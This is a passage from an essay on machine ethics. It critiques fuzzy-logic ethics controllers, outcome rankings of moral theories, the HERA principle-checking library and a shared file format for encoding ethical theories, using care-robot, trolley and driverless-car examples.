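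Elkan also explains why fuzzy controllers succeed despite the logical problems. They usually have fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule uses another rule's conclusion, so errors can't build up through a chain of reasoning. Engineers or learning programs adjust the numbers repeatedly until the machine performs well. Serchuk, in *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's sharp distinction between controllers and reasoning systems, but agrees that fuzzy logicians still have to show why their method is a good model of vagueness and uncertainty.

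Ethics controllers lack some of these advantages. Narayanan's design is small, but its combining controller uses the conclusions of the two evaluators. Dyoub and Lisi's care robot similarly derives a risk from the facts and then an action from the risk. Adjustment is the bigger difficulty, because an engineer can measure whether a steam engine keeps a steady speed but not whether a car was right to overrule its driver. METHAD's developers used ethicists' verdicts instead of measurements, which is reasonable but makes the controller only as reliable as those verdicts.

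### Maxims, consent and character

Whatever the numbers mean, an evaluator can represent a theory only if it receives the facts needed to apply that theory. A Kantian would want to know the maxim behind taking control. A car might take over to protect the people on the road, or because its manufacturer wants to reduce insurance claims, with the same distance and speed readings in both cases. Consent matters too, but the sensor readings could be identical whether the driver had agreed to an emergency take-over by switching the feature on or refused it by switching the feature off.

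Narayanan describes virtue ethics as acting in ways that exhibit virtuous character traits, which allow us to fulfil our function. By that standard, the combining controller is virtuous in the way a sharp knife is good, because it fulfils its function. But a tool can fulfil its function well and still serve a bad purpose, as a lie detector may when it helps a dictator find dissidents.

Moral virtue requires more than joining the verdicts "right" and "good" with an "and". A coward may do something right and good only because everyone is watching. A controller at least behaves consistently, and responding to the right considerations is arguably part of having a virtue. But for Aristotle, virtue also requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a difficult situation. Narayanan's combining controller has no rule for the difficult situations in which right and good conflict.

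### Writing any theory as a ranking

Another defence of scoring draws on work by James Dreier, Douglas Portmore and other philosophers. They have argued that a ranking of outcomes can reproduce the verdicts of any plausible moral theory if everything that matters morally under the theory is counted as part of the outcome.

Suppose a theory forbids Ann to kill one person even if doing so would stop two others from each committing a murder. Ranking outcomes by the number of killings would require Ann to kill. But an outcome can also include who does the killing, so Ann's ranking can put "Ann kills one person" below "two others each kill one person". Another agent, Bob, would have his own ranking, with killings by Bob at the bottom.

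Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories can't be represented this way. If consequentialism means maximising the good, and the good is the same for everyone, Ann and Bob cannot have separate rankings. A ranking of a few options also always puts at least one at the top, so it can't represent a theory that makes every option wrong. Hurka discusses such a case from Greek tragedy, in which Agamemnon must either kill his daughter or fail in his duty to the army he leads, and acts wrongly either way. A theory's verdicts in different choices must also be consistent with a single ranking. No ranking can match a theory that requires A when the choice is between A and B, B when it is between B and C, and C when it is between C and A.

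The claim helps designers less than it seems to. A controller with a suitable ranking could choose exactly as a Kantian would, but the ranking would not include the Kantian's reasons. It would also give only an order, so it would provide no basis for scoring an action 0.6 rather than 0.9. The controller would also have to recognise the outcomes, which requires information about who would do the killing for Ann's ranking, and about what people have promised for a theory about promises.

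### The charge against mixing theories

Dyoub and Lisi (2024) reject designs that mix theories for two reasons. First, they argue that someone who judges an act by its consequences is not a deontologist, and someone who thinks an act can be right regardless of its consequences is not a utilitarian. Second, they think the theories were meant to explain what makes acts right, not to serve as decision procedures.

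The objection is sound against anyone who claims that a merged score is faithful to both utilitarianism and Kant. A utilitarian thinks that only consequences matter, so a controller that gives consequences half the weight is not half utilitarian. The objection does not apply to someone who is unsure which theory is true, because they do not accept both.

Ross's theory includes duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, avoid harming people and do good. Only some of these duties concern an action's effects, but they all belong to one theory, so a controller can consider both promises and welfare without combining two incompatible theories.

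Narayanan's design would need new labels and a new rule to be faithful to Ross, though. In Ross's theory, an act is right if the duties in its favour outweigh those against it, so "right" describes the final balance and cannot be one of the inputs. The two evaluators would instead output the strengths of individual duties, and the combining controller would compare them. Suppose taking control fulfils a duty of strength 9 to prevent an injury and breaks a duty of strength 4 to respect the driver's wishes. Ross would call taking control right, but a controller that requires every assessment to be favourable would not approve it.

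Someone still has to decide how strong each duty is. Ross gave no formula for this and relied on judgement in each case. Dyoub and Lisi complain that two earlier medical programs based on such duties weighted them without a clear basis. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to their own later framework, in which a single assumed expert supplied the weights for physical harm, autonomy and trust.

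### Separate principles, one causal model

A robot can also apply several principles without merging them. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe a software library that applies each principle to the same model of a situation. The model lists the possible actions and their consequences, with a value for each, and specifies which causes which and what the agent intends. A program then checks whether each action satisfies the logical formula for each principle.

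In one of their cases, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will end up in a junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but it works, and he becomes healthier. The false belief has a value of −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. In another case, a boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest passenger into the sea. The third is the trolley problem. The principles give these verdicts on acting:

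| Principle | Lie to the man | Throw the passenger overboard | Divert the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: choose the highest total value | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pareto: avoid any option that another improves on without making anything worse | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect: never use harm as a means | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

The doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because the man's false belief is the means of getting him to exercise. In the trolley case, the death of the person on the side track does nothing to save the five, so the program classifies it as a side effect. An evaluator that received only the total values could not distinguish means from side effects.

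The verdict on the boat is more doubtful. The program counts an action as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The passenger would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as causing his death. By the same test, a gunman doesn't cause a death if a second gunman would have killed the victim a moment later. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate definitions of causation exist, but they do not use them here.

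Their software can also produce a degree with a clear meaning. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people, and does not know whether humans consider cakes and deaths good or bad. It starts with four equally likely possibilities and updates their probabilities when it sees people praise or condemn something. Its belief that baking is permissible is the total probability of the possibilities in which a given principle permits baking:

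| Principle | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pareto | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The praise doesn't change the utilitarian figure, because under utilitarianism baking a good cake is still wrong if killing would be even better. The 0.80 here means that the robot is 80 percent sure that the principle permits baking, whereas a fuzzy degree of rightness has no such definite interpretation.

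Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles give conflicting verdicts could hesitate and ask a human. This suits the robot with the junkyard story, since the man's exercise can wait, but a driverless car often has no time to ask. Following the majority verdict would favour consequences, because two of the three principles depend on nothing else.

### Four theories in one file format

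Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, try to describe whole theories in a common format so that a user could choose one, adjust it within limits and load it into a machine. Each file records whether the theory judges consequences, which kinds of being matter, and which principles it contains. Each principle has a short description, a yes-or-no entry for whether it is morally good, and an entry for the people it applies to.

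The format captures some differences between theories well. The files for utilitarianism and egoism contain the same five human needs, such as safety and love, but everyone's needs count in the utilitarian file and only the agent's count in the egoist one. However, the utilitarian file limits the beings that matter to humans. Norcross gives equal consideration to the interests of sentient animals, so he could not use it to record his own utilitarianism.

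The format also doesn't record how much each person gains or loses. In one example, a smart home discovers that a family's teenage daughter is smoking marijuana. Under the utilitarian argument, the home should call the police, because the call would be bad for the family but good for public safety, and the public has more members. A utilitarian would also consider the size of the gains and losses. A tiny improvement in public safety might not justify having the girl arrested.

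Kant's theory becomes two principles, "universally willable" and "mere means". Whoever applies these labels must still make the difficult decision of whether an act fits them. Rautenbach and Keet argue that diverting a trolley treats the worker on the other track as a mere means to saving five people. But the rescue would succeed even if the worker were not there, so the program of Lindner and colleagues classifies the death as a side effect. Rautenbach and Keet leave out intentions because they think including them would overcomplicate the task, but without intentions it is hard to say what anyone is using as a means.

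In another example, the outcome depends on reasoning outside the file. Mia, a very drunk alcoholic, asks her care robot for another drink. Each file sets a limit on how drunk a person can be before their requests no longer count. In the egoist argument, Mia is 85 percent drunk and the limit is 30 percent, so the robot may ignore her request, and it refuses because more alcohol would harm her. The Kantian file sets the limit at 50 percent, which she also exceeds, but the Kantian argument does not apply it. Its conclusion is that refusing would wrongly override her rational autonomy.

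Principles within a single theory can conflict too. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a Christian who must either lie to an axe murderer or reveal where his mother is, and they count both as breaking a commandment. Their format records no priorities, so a program that used it would report the conflict without resolving it. They suggest adding weights or an order of importance, which the user would have to supply.
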